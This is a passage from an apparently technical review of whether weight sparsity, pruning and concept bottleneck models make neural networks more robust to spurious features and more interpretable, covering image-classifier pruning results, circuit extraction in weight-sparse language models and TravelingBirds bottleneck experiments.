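Another way to constrain a neural network is to remove some of its connections. This might remove the ones that respond to noise or a misleading background, but it might also remove ones the network needs for rare cases. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, and most researchers made these networks sparse to save memory and computing time, not to interpret them.

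### Ways to make a network sparse

The sparsity ratio is the share of a network's weights that are zero:

S = 1 − (nonzero weights) / (weights in the dense network).

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so it keeps 23 million at S = 0.1 and 2.6 million at S = 0.9.

The traditional method of making a network sparse is to train a dense network, delete the weights closest to zero and fine-tune the rest. Gradual magnitude pruning instead deletes those weights in steps during training.

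Lottery-ticket methods look for a small subnetwork that trains well by itself. The best-known version trains the whole network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the others to their values from early in training, and trains again, repeating this until the network is sparse enough. A variant keeps the trained values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. Edge-popup leaves the weights at their random starting values and learns only which ones to delete.

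Dynamic sparse training starts with a sparse network and regularly removes the weakest connections and adds new ones, either at random or where, judging by the gradient, they would reduce the loss fastest. A connection removed too early can therefore be added back.

### The same sparsity, opposite effects

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, applied gradual magnitude pruning to ResNet-50, with 30 training runs at each sparsity level. At 90% sparsity, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.6%, a relative loss of about 5%. The relative loss was 8% on brightened images and 40% on images with shot noise. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, similarly found that the amount of pruning a network tolerates varies a lot between tasks, so in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to how much pruning is safe.

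Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, suspected that the pruning method caused the drop in accuracy on corrupted images. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, using five architectures and sparsity ratios from 0.5 to 0.95. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning again reduced accuracy on corrupted images, but the lottery-ticket methods increased it. Methods that rewind and retrain gave moderate gains on both clean and corrupted images. Methods that prune a random network gave larger gains on corrupted images. In some cases their clean accuracy was slightly below the dense network's, so those gains didn't come from a better classifier overall.

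The sparsity ratios were the same for every method, so the number of zeros can't explain the difference, but the amount of training might. Rewinding trains the network several times, while the dense baseline was presumably trained once. A dense network with the same total training would be a better comparison.

Later results are less favourable. Ayle, Rachwan and colleagues tried eight pruning methods on a ResNet-18 in *On the Robustness and Anomaly Detection of Sparse Neural Networks* (2022), and most only maintained accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. They got a clearer gain, from 66.2% to 70.0% accuracy on corrupted images, when they took a trained network and learned which half of its weights to delete while showing it noisy images. But the dense network had apparently trained only on clean images, and training on noisy images is a common way to improve robustness without pruning.

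### Dynamic sparse training and noise

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*, report that a ResNet-34 with half its weights beat its dense twin on 18 of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-100-C. That sounds like a big win, but the average gains are mostly small. These are accuracies on corrupted data, in percent, with the range over three dynamic methods:

| Test | Network | Sparsity ratio | Dense | Sparse |
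|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG-16 | 0.4 | 73.32 | 73.32–73.64 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-34 | 0.4 | 51.65 | 51.78–52.56 |
| TinyImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.4 | 15.42 | 15.82–16.50 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 38.38 | 38.64–38.72 |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT (a transformer) | 0.1 | 54.68 | 54.73–55.15 |
| UCF101 videos | 3D ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 51.14 | 52.71–53.57 |
| UCF101 videos | I3D | 0.1 | 53.58 | 55.00–56.30 |

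The gains are at most about one point on images and 2.7 points on videos. The ImageNet networks are also barely sparse, keeping 90% of their weights.

Ordinary regularizers may achieve much of the same effect as sparsity. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, raised the dense ResNet-34's accuracy on corrupted images from 51.68% to 54.75%. Dynamic sparsity added 0.92 points without mixup but only 0.18 with it. Wu and colleagues call the two techniques complementary, but these results make them look more like two ways of getting the same benefit.

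ImageNet-R tests another kind of shift, using drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The dense network scored 37.8% on it, and the sparse ones scored 38.3% to 40.0%. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected test set, the averages were practically equal, at 71.8% for the dense network and 71.6% to 72.1% for the sparse ones.

The largest gains were on noise. On ImageNet-C, one sparse network scored nearly 25% higher than the dense one under the most severe impulse and Gaussian noise. This is a relative gain, like a rise from 8% to 10%.

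To find out why, the researchers removed either the high or the low frequencies from the test images. High frequencies carry fine detail, such as edges and texture, and low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour. The sparse networks did better than the dense ones without the high frequencies, but both did about equally badly without the low ones. The sparse networks therefore seem to depend less on fine detail, which noise damages most.

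Hooker and colleagues found the opposite on the same architecture, with noise causing the largest losses. Their networks had a sparsity ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.1 and were trained with a different method. In a small test by Wu and colleagues on corrupted pictures of clothing, the dense network scored 19.8%, while dynamic networks with a sparsity of 0.95 scored 25.0% to 27.4%. High sparsity alone therefore doesn't have to hurt, although none of the networks did well on this test, where guessing would score 10%.

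### Keeping the weights that domains agree on

In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) consider whether different kinds of training data give consistent evidence about a weight, whereas most pruning methods use the weight's size. Their datasets contain several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. A network trains on all but one domain and is tested out of distribution on the one left out.

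For each weight, they compute a separate gradient g for each training domain. Its sign tells whether increasing the weight would raise or lower the loss on that domain. The weight's sensitivity is

sensitivity = − average of sign(gₘ) × sign(gₙ) over all pairs of domains m and n.

With three training domains, this is −1 if all the signs agree and +1/3 if one differs. Three random signs would all agree a quarter of the time, so a single measurement is weak evidence, and the method keeps a running average.

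Each weight also has a learned score λ. The network keeps the weight if λ − α × sensitivity is above zero, where α sets how strongly agreement affects the result. With α = 2, full agreement adds 2 to the score and one disagreeing domain subtracts 2/3. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels and reach a target sparsity, but leaves the original weights unchanged.

These are the OOD accuracies for a ResNet-50, in percent:

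| Dataset | Dense | S = 0.2 | S = 0.4 | S = 0.6 | S = 0.8 | Share of dense accuracy kept at S = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 86.0 | 100% |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.1 | 72.8 | 94% |
| OfficeHome | 67.7 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 62.3 | 92% |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 46.4 | 86% |
| DomainNet | 43.6 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 43.5 | 100% |
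| Average | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 62.2 | 95% |

The paper's headline claim, that the method keeps over 98% of the dense network's OOD accuracy at 80% sparsity, is true of PACS and DomainNet but not of the other three datasets or the average. At 40% sparsity, the method gains about two points on PACS and OfficeHome and loses three on TerraIncognita, so the average hardly changes. TerraIncognita contains photographs of animals taken by fixed cameras, and each test uses a camera location absent from training. It is arguably the closest of the five datasets to the waterbird problem, because each location has its own background.

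The sparsity ratio is also hard to choose. Accuracy on the training domains stayed nearly perfect as the network lost weights, so it did little to reveal the drop in OOD accuracy. When Sazdar and colleagues used validation data from the training domains to choose the best network, the chosen networks had sparsity ratios between 0.63 and 0.79 and an average OOD accuracy of 63.2%, 2.5 points below the dense network. Fixing the ratio at 0.2 or 0.4 in advance would instead have given an average gain of 0.2 points.

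Turning off the agreement rule, by setting α to zero, made almost no difference until the networks became quite sparse. The gains at moderate sparsity may therefore come from the long extra round of training used to choose the weights, which had no equivalent for the dense network. Deleting the smallest 40% of weights without further training left PACS accuracy unchanged and lowered OfficeHome accuracy by 0.7 points.

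Some of the dense baselines also look weak. The method's largest gain at 60% sparsity was on OfficeHome with networks trained with CORAL, which makes features from different domains statistically similar. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.7%, but the same paper lists a published score of 68.6% for dense CORAL on this dataset.

A more basic limit is that the rule can only detect a shortcut that works differently in at least one training domain. If waterbirds appear on water in every training domain, the gradients for a weight that detects water can agree across domains, and the rule will then keep that weight.

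Heavy pruning changed which inputs caused failures. On OfficeHome, a network with 80% sparsity scored 62.2% on the unseen domain, five points below the dense network. Under a weak adversarial attack, it scored 36.1% and the dense network 24.8%. These attacks took at most ten steps, so a longer search might have found more errors. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used stronger attacks on networks trained to resist attacks. Sparsity raised accuracy under attack by at most 0.6 points. They also report a much smaller gap between training and test accuracy, but test accuracy hardly rose, so most of the narrowing must have come from lower training accuracy.

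### Which images the pruned networks get wrong

Average accuracy can also hide uneven losses within ID data. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Hooker and colleagues tested whether pruning changed the class's accuracy by more or less than it changed overall accuracy. The difference was statistically significant for 637 classes at S = 0.9. At S = 0.3 it was significant for 68, not many more than the 50 or so expected by chance at a 5% threshold. The losses were more concentrated than the gains, with a few classes accounting for much of the lost accuracy.

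The pruned and unpruned networks usually gave different answers on certain images, which made up about 10% of the ImageNet test set at S = 0.9. These images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images.

Some of these images were hard because the task was badly defined. In one study, 85 participants judged that 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and that the official label was wrong or inadequate for 20%, compared with 9%. A pruned network that disagrees with a doubtful label may not have lost anything useful. But in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the affected images disproportionately had uncommon attributes, so the harm could fall on particular groups of people.

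*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* offers an explanation for such uneven losses. Deleting weights changes the full list of weights by some amount Δ, and a group's loss then changes by roughly

g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient of that group's loss and H, the Hessian, describes its curvature. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) identifies differences in these two quantities as the key factors. If a network has fitted a group only loosely, or in a way that depends on precise weight values, the same deletion will cost that group more. The paper also reports that a modified form of retraining removes most of the disparity, so uneven harm isn't an unavoidable result of sparsity.

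### Is the number of weights the problem?

If large networks rely on shortcuts because they have room to memorize the exceptions, smaller networks should do better. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by varying the size of dense models. They weighted rare groups more heavily during training so that every group counted equally in the loss.

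On CelebA, the task was to tell whether a person had blond hair, which correlated with gender. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the images in the group where it did worst. Widening the network improved average accuracy but raised the worst-group error above 60%. On the waterbird images, the best model used 90 random features of each image and had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Models large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

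A simulation from the same study helps explain this. It has 3,000 training examples, each with noisy core features that reflect the label and clearer spurious features that match it 90% of the time. The noise levels imply that the best rule using only the core features would misclassify about 16% of examples. A rule based on the spurious features would misclassify 10%. A large model can memorize the examples its rule gets wrong, which number about 480 for the core rule and 300 for the spurious rule. If training favors memorizing fewer examples, the model will rely on the spurious features. Once it has memorized the exceptions, their loss is close to zero, so giving them extra weight does little.

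A small model can't memorize the minority-group examples, so giving them extra weight forces it to use the core features. In the simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models.

But making the model larger was harmful only with certain data. When the groups were equal in size, a model relying on the spurious rule would have had to memorize half the examples, and large models did better than all the small ones. They also did better when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise. On the real images, removing most of the majority examples let a large model match a small one trained on all the data, even though less than 5% of the data remained.

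Small models also needed the extra weight on rare groups, since with ordinary training the worst-group error was high at every size. Similarly, in the 2019 waterbird study from the first section, a strong penalty on the model's weights helped only when combined with a loss that focused on the worst group. Most pruned networks are trained on the ordinary average loss, so this work gives little reason to expect that pruning will make them stop relying on a shortcut.

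Many pruned networks are probably still too large for this effect. Wu and colleagues' half-sparse ResNet-34 has 10.7 million weights for 50,000 training images, or more than 200 per image. Pruning can also remove the memorized exceptions without replacing the shortcut. To locate the parts of a network involved in memorization, *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) prunes channels from a ResNet-50 trained on the waterbird images and measures training accuracy for each combination of bird and background. Removing those parts would make the network do worse on waterbirds on land, but would not by itself make it rely more on the bird.

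When a network is both sparse and free of shortcuts, one property may not have caused the other. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) attributes both to a large learning rate.

### Why noise and shortcuts come apart

A network that ignores fine detail will cope better with noise, but it can still rely on the background, which is often large and smooth. In an invented example, water and land differ by 60 units of brightness, and the noise at each pixel is independent with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging each block of 4×4 pixels reduces the noise to 5 but leaves the difference between water and land at 60. That difference therefore grows from 3 times the noise to 12 times, which makes the background easier to detect.

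Suppose the bird's bill is one pixel wide and also differs from its surroundings by 60 units. It fills four of the 16 pixels in a block, so averaging reduces the difference to 15. That is three times the reduced noise, the same ratio as before, so the filter makes the background much clearer without making the bill any clearer. A bird's overall outline would survive better than its bill, so the filter doesn't always favour the shortcut, but it doesn't inherently favour the bird either.

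Corruption benchmarks can't reveal this problem, because they leave each object on its original background. A network that classified birds by the water behind them could score well on noisy versions of the same photographs. To find out whether dynamic sparse training weakens shortcuts, researchers would have to test the same networks on images where the background no longer predicts the label.

Removing parts of the image is a more direct way to remove a shortcut than removing weights, but whether it works depends on where the shortcut is. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) studies networks that drop image patches to save computation. In the waterbird images, the shortcut is the background, which has its own patches. In CelebA, the shortcut is part of the person, so masking the background leaves it in place.

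### Few of these networks are readable

Few of these studies measured interpretability, and those that did measured it only in limited ways. Wu and colleagues compared heat maps for a handful of images. The sparse networks' maps highlighted smaller regions, such as a cat's face instead of its face and body, although the map for a bear on a complex background still included some of the surroundings. Sazdar and colleagues call their networks highly interpretable and support this with a histogram of the scores used to decide which weights to keep. The scores rank the weights by importance, but they don't show what a weight detects or how the network combines it with millions of others.

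Removing 10% of a ResNet-50's weights leaves 23 million, too many for anyone to follow the computation by hand. Much sparser networks may be no easier to understand, since Zhang found that pruning did not shrink the circuits behind individual classes. Researchers measured circuit size directly in the weight-sparse language models discussed in the first section. Measuring both circuit size and OOD accuracy in these image networks would show whether the ones that handle noise better are also easier to understand.

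## Does sparsity in language models remove failures or only make them visible?

The sparse image networks in the previous section kept too many weights for anyone to follow. Researchers have since trained much sparser language models and traced some of their behaviour connection by connection. In one case, they used the connections they had traced to predict an error on unfamiliar inputs. The sparse model made the error, but so did ordinary dense models.

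### Training with one weight in a thousand

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads gather information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages, and layers of neurons then process each token separately. In a dense transformer, a neuron has many connections and often responds to several unrelated things.

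For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To extract the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of network parts that could keep the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They switched off every other part by fixing its output at its average value over the training data.

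The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Averaged over these tasks, the circuits are about 16 times smaller than in dense models, as the first section reported. When the researchers switched off only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed.

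These sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions. The researchers had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to reach the capability of the best dense ones.

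Limiting the activations may take fewer resources than limiting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. A dense model needed 1,024 neurons per layer to reach the same loss. To measure readability, they had another language model describe a neuron from the text that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on other text. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one (chance is 50%). A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached 67%, so most of the gain came from the sparsity, not the extra neurons.

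### A circuit that counts brackets

One of OpenAI's tasks is to finish a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat, or two if it has other lists inside it. The circuit selects the number of brackets in three steps.

First, the circuit marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, weighting each token nearly equally, and the rest of the circuit uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A second attention head turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. This head has a "sink", an extra option with a fixed score that absorbs attention. When the average is low, almost all the attention goes to the sink and the head has little effect, but when the average is high, the attention moves to real tokens and the head promotes the double bracket.

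The weak point is the averaging. In a simplified version, each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the circuit chooses two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets (right) |
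| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three unmatched brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | two brackets (wrong) |

A different threshold would only change the lengths at which the model fails. With n tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 1/n and two give 2/n, so a threshold t separates them only when n is between 1/t and 2/t. A threshold of 0.15 works from 7 to 13 tokens, and a threshold of 0.015 works from 67 to 133.

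The OpenAI researchers predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, then produced them. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets led the model to close a flat list with two brackets. Very long nested lists led it to use only one, and this error closely followed the drop in the circuit's average. They tested the long lists on the full model, with nothing switched off. Dense models of similar capability failed on long lists too. (The researchers don't report trying the misleading comment on dense models.)

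The tiny recurrent network that Lan and colleagues found for aⁿbⁿ doesn't have this problem, because it counts instead of averaging and so is correct at every length. The averaging mechanism is also readable, but it fails at some lengths.

### What the shared failure means

In this case, sparsity made the failure visible without removing it. This isn't very surprising. The simplified circuit for the faulty rule has only seven parts and four connections, so limiting the number of connections does little to push training toward a better rule.

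We can't tell from this result how often sparse and dense models share failures. The researchers studied circuits for only three tasks, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also designed the test inputs to trigger the error. A tester who had never seen the circuit might well have tried long lists anyway. The misleading comment is better evidence that reading the model is useful, because it is a less obvious test.

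The dense models might instead fail on long lists for a different reason, such as the dilution of attention that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoided on large graphs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, every attention head that looks at the whole text must eventually suffer this dilution as the text gets longer. Setting most of a network's weights to zero doesn't prevent it, so it would affect the sparse models too.

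Making attention sparse can stop irrelevant tokens from diluting it. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a form of attention that can give these tokens a weight of exactly zero. In one version, if two brackets have equal scores at least half a point above every other token's, each gets half the attention, whether there are ten other tokens or ten thousand. But this alone would not repair the bracket counter. One bracket with all the attention gives the same average as two brackets with half each, so the head could no longer tell one bracket from two.

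Dense models also make bracket errors unrelated to length. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested seven dense models on short lines of code that needed one to four closing parentheses. Every model was perfect with one or two, but all four GPT-2 models scored 0% with four. The researchers found many components inside the models that each promoted an answer, but only a few were reliable. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%, so these models already had a working mechanism, but the unreliable components outweighed it. A sparse model can hold fewer competing mechanisms and might make fewer errors of this kind, but Rai and colleagues did not test any sparse models.

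Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models behave alike more generally. The OpenAI researchers found that tokens that were hard for one to predict were mostly hard for the other, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starts. But they measured this on ordinary text, and rare failures would barely affect the correlation.

Making a network sparse after training can also create a failure. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had identified 26 attention heads that do this task. After Faumi removed 30% of the neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights, the heads that normally promote the right name promoted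 the wrong one. The model was right only 17.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. All 26 heads were still in place, so checking only that the circuit was intact would have missed the failure.

### When a circuit misstates the model

A prediction based on an extracted circuit can also be wrong because the circuit misrepresents the model. In an independent replication, weight-sparse transformers trained on simple English stories again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, but some of the circuits did not behave like the model they came from.

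One task used prompts of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. The replication extracted circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name. Two rules give the right pronoun on all such prompts. One is to use the gender of the first name, and the other is to use the opposite of the second name's gender. If both names are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

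The full model got 89% of the opposite-gender prompts right and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule. In the replication, 77 of 100 extraction runs with different random seeds reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender prompts, while others handled them well. Anyone who extracted one of the failing circuits would have predicted an OOD failure that the full model did not have.

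Extracting a circuit is a kind of training, and more than one circuit can fit the data, just as more than one classifier could fit the waterbird photographs. The search keeps parts that let the circuit do well on the prompts, which may not be the parts that the full model relied on.

The search can produce behaviour that the model never learned. In a nonsense version of the task, the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 parts compared with about ten for the sensible version. Some parts also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the extracted circuit.

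According to the replication, these results show a flaw in the extraction method, not in sparse training. The replication also switched parts off by setting them to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. It is not yet clear whether sparse models still have much smaller circuits under a stricter method. The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which the parts outside the circuit take values from other inputs instead of a constant average.

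This objection doesn't undermine their prediction about long lists, because they checked it on the full model. Researchers can use a circuit to choose which unfamiliar inputs to test, but they still have to run the full model on those inputs.

Comparisons between circuits can also be unreliable. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from a dense transformer and from one with 75% of its weights at zero, both trained to write the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the ten most used attention heads in each and got an overlap of 0.67, where 1 would mean the same ten heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the method always broke ties in the same order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. The 0.67 overlap is therefore not enough to show that sparse and dense models fail through the same mechanism.

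### Can people read the rest of the model?

Circuits cover only the tasks researchers chose to study, and an OOD failure may come from another part of the network. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead tried to describe single weights over the whole training distribution.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A function passed only if restoring the weight just at the places it picked out recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The function also had to pick out no more than half of the text, since one that picked out every token would otherwise pass.

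These are the shares of nonzero weights with a description that passed on new text:

| Model | One new sample | Reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense), varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Weight sparsity clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The paper's headline range of 12% to 31% is higher than the stricter test supports.

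Some of the other weights may have clear roles that the functions couldn't capture. The functions mostly used one token and its neighbours, and none tracked a state such as being inside an open string, which is the kind of condition a bracket counter depends on. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

All the new text came from the same distribution as the old, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave distribution shift for later work. A weight that matters only at "import" in ordinary Python could matter elsewhere in unusual code.

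### Predicting the rule without finding the mechanism

OOD behaviour may be predictable without an accurate account of the mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* studied 270 small, dense transformers that classified bracket strings as valid or invalid. In training, every valid string, such as (()), had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested. Every invalid string broke both rules. The OOD strings, such as )(, had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so a model that counted brackets would accept them and a model that checked nesting would reject them. All the models scored at least 99% on in-distribution strings.

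The researchers looked at which positions the attention heads focused on in ID strings. In some models, a head distinguished the positions where the string up to that point had more closing brackets than opening ones. Any such position proves that the string is badly nested. Among both two-layer and three-layer models, those with such a head were more likely to use the nesting rule on OOD strings. One-layer models never had such a head and never learned the nesting rule. A similar pattern predicted the rule in 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

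To test whether these heads carry out the nesting check, the researchers forced all the heads in a bracket model to spread their attention evenly. OOD accuracy fell in models with one type of nesting head, as expected, but rose in models with another, much more common type. Heads of the more common type had been making the models less likely to follow the rule that their presence predicted. In the question models, disabling the heads made almost no difference.

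The same intervention lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average but had large effects OOD. Someone who tested the heads only on familiar strings could have concluded that they hardly mattered. Extracted circuits have the same problem, because the search discards whatever isn't needed for the chosen prompts.

A warning sign can be useful even if it doesn't cause the failure, but someone first has to show that it is reliable. Here that took hundreds of models whose OOD behaviour the researchers could measure. OpenAI's prediction about long lists needed only one model, because it came from following the steps of a computation. But none of the 270 models was sparse, so predicting a failure doesn't always require an interpretability constraint.

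The study also tested an ordinary regularizer, weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. Weight decay made counting more common in models with one or three layers and nesting more common in models with two. Without it, some one-layer models judged OOD strings by their first bracket alone. They couldn't have been using this rule ID, where it would have mislabelled half of the invalid strings. Which rule weight decay favoured therefore depended on the model's depth, and there is no obvious reason to expect weight sparsity to be more consistent.

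### Sparse and dense models on shifted data

No study seems to have compared weight-sparse and dense language models of equal loss on a broad set of out-of-distribution tests, and the closest experiments each leave out something important.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that the loss of OpenAI's sparse model, which was trained on code, rose from 2.34 on Python code to 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. Any model trained on code would probably do worse on French, and without a dense model for comparison, we can't tell whether sparsity made the increase larger or smaller.

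*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) compares sparse and dense attention under a distribution shift, testing models trained on simple stories on text from Simple English Wikipedia. Several kinds of sparse attention had about the same loss as dense attention, and one variant did best overall. This is only one shift, and sparse attention doesn't give a network the few connections that make circuits easy to trace.

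Sheng and Fu came closest with their proof-writing models, which all had the same architecture and amount of training data. After reinforcement learning, the dense models solved 93.9% of ordinary test problems, and models with 90% of their weights at zero solved 98.4%. They then tested dense and 75%-sparse models on four shifts: changes to the irrelevant premises, relabelled problems, problems with the goal placed first, and deeper proofs. They report average accuracy across the dense and sparse models, which fell from 95.8% on ordinary problems to between 0.4% and 2.9% on the shifted ones.

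Averaging the two kinds of model hides any difference between them, but it puts a limit on how much sparsity can have helped. If both kinds had equal weight, the sparse models scored at most 6% on each of the four shifts, even if the dense models got every problem wrong.

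## Do concept bottlenecks protect against spurious features?

A concept bottleneck model has to predict the label from a fixed list of human-named concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked bill". This specifies which features the model should use, which a limit on the number of connections doesn't do. Even when no concept on the list describes the background, the background often influences the predicted label, because the neural network that predicts the concepts receives the whole image.

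### Two stages and three ways to train them

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn any standard network into a bottleneck. A concept predictor g converts an input x into one score per concept, and a label predictor f converts the scores into a label, so the whole model is f(g(x)). Each training example needs a label and a full set of concept annotations. There are three ways to train the two parts:

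- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from images and f to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts only work together at test time.
- Sequential training teaches g first, then teaches f to predict the label from g's scores.
- Joint training teaches both at once, minimizing the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. With a very small λ, the result is close to a standard network.

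A person can also correct a trained model's concept scores. If the model's output includes a bone spur on an X-ray and a radiologist recognizes it as an artefact, she can change that score and rerun f. Researchers call this an intervention. Interventions are a useful test of the design because correcting every concept should make the label as accurate as the concepts allow.

On the ordinary CUB bird photographs, with 200 species and 112 concepts, the bottleneck models did somewhat worse than a standard network. Any advantage they have on shifted data therefore doesn't come from being better at the original task.

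### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

To test this, Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and gave each species its own randomly chosen type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Robins might all appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test. This is harsher than the waterbird data of Sagawa and colleagues because the background matches the species for every training bird. In the waterbird data, 5% of the training birds were on the other background.

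These are the shares of birds that each model misclassified, with separate models trained for each dataset:

| Model | Ordinary CUB | TravelingBirds, shuffled places |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottlenecks made 13 to 15 percentage points fewer errors on the shuffled places, but they still got about half the birds wrong.

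Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to many species sharing each concept. Suppose 50 of the 200 species have black wings. Those birds appear in 50 unrelated types of place, so no single kind of background goes with black wings. A standard network only has to link each species to one type of background, such as black-billed cuckoos to forest paths.

The background still contains enough information to predict every concept perfectly in training, because each place identifies a species and all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. But to use this shortcut for black wings, a network would have to memorize which 50 of the 200 places go with black-winged species. That takes about 160 bits, while a detector for black wings works on every species. The bottleneck therefore makes the shortcut complex relative to the intended rule, but the network could still learn it. This protection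 would be much weaker for a concept that only one species has, because the place would predict the concept as easily as the species.

The concept predictors got about 3% of concepts wrong on ordinary CUB, or roughly four per photograph, and about 7% wrong on TravelingBirds, or roughly eight. Similar species can differ in only a few concepts, so eight errors may be enough to change the predicted species.

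The standard network in this comparison never received the concept labels, so those labels might explain part or all of the improvement. On ordinary CUB, a standard network that also learned to predict the concepts had the lowest error of all, 16.2%, but Koh and colleagues left it out of their TravelingBirds comparison. They also warn against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

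### Information hidden in a score

The label predictor usually receives a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, not a yes-or-no answer. These scores can carry information about the label that isn't part of the concept's meaning, which is called leakage.

Suppose a model looks at two birds with dark wings. It gives the wing-colour score 0.74 to the bird on water and 0.71 to the bird on land. Anyone reading the scores would conclude that both birds probably have dark wings. But the label predictor can calculate

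200 × (score − 0.725),

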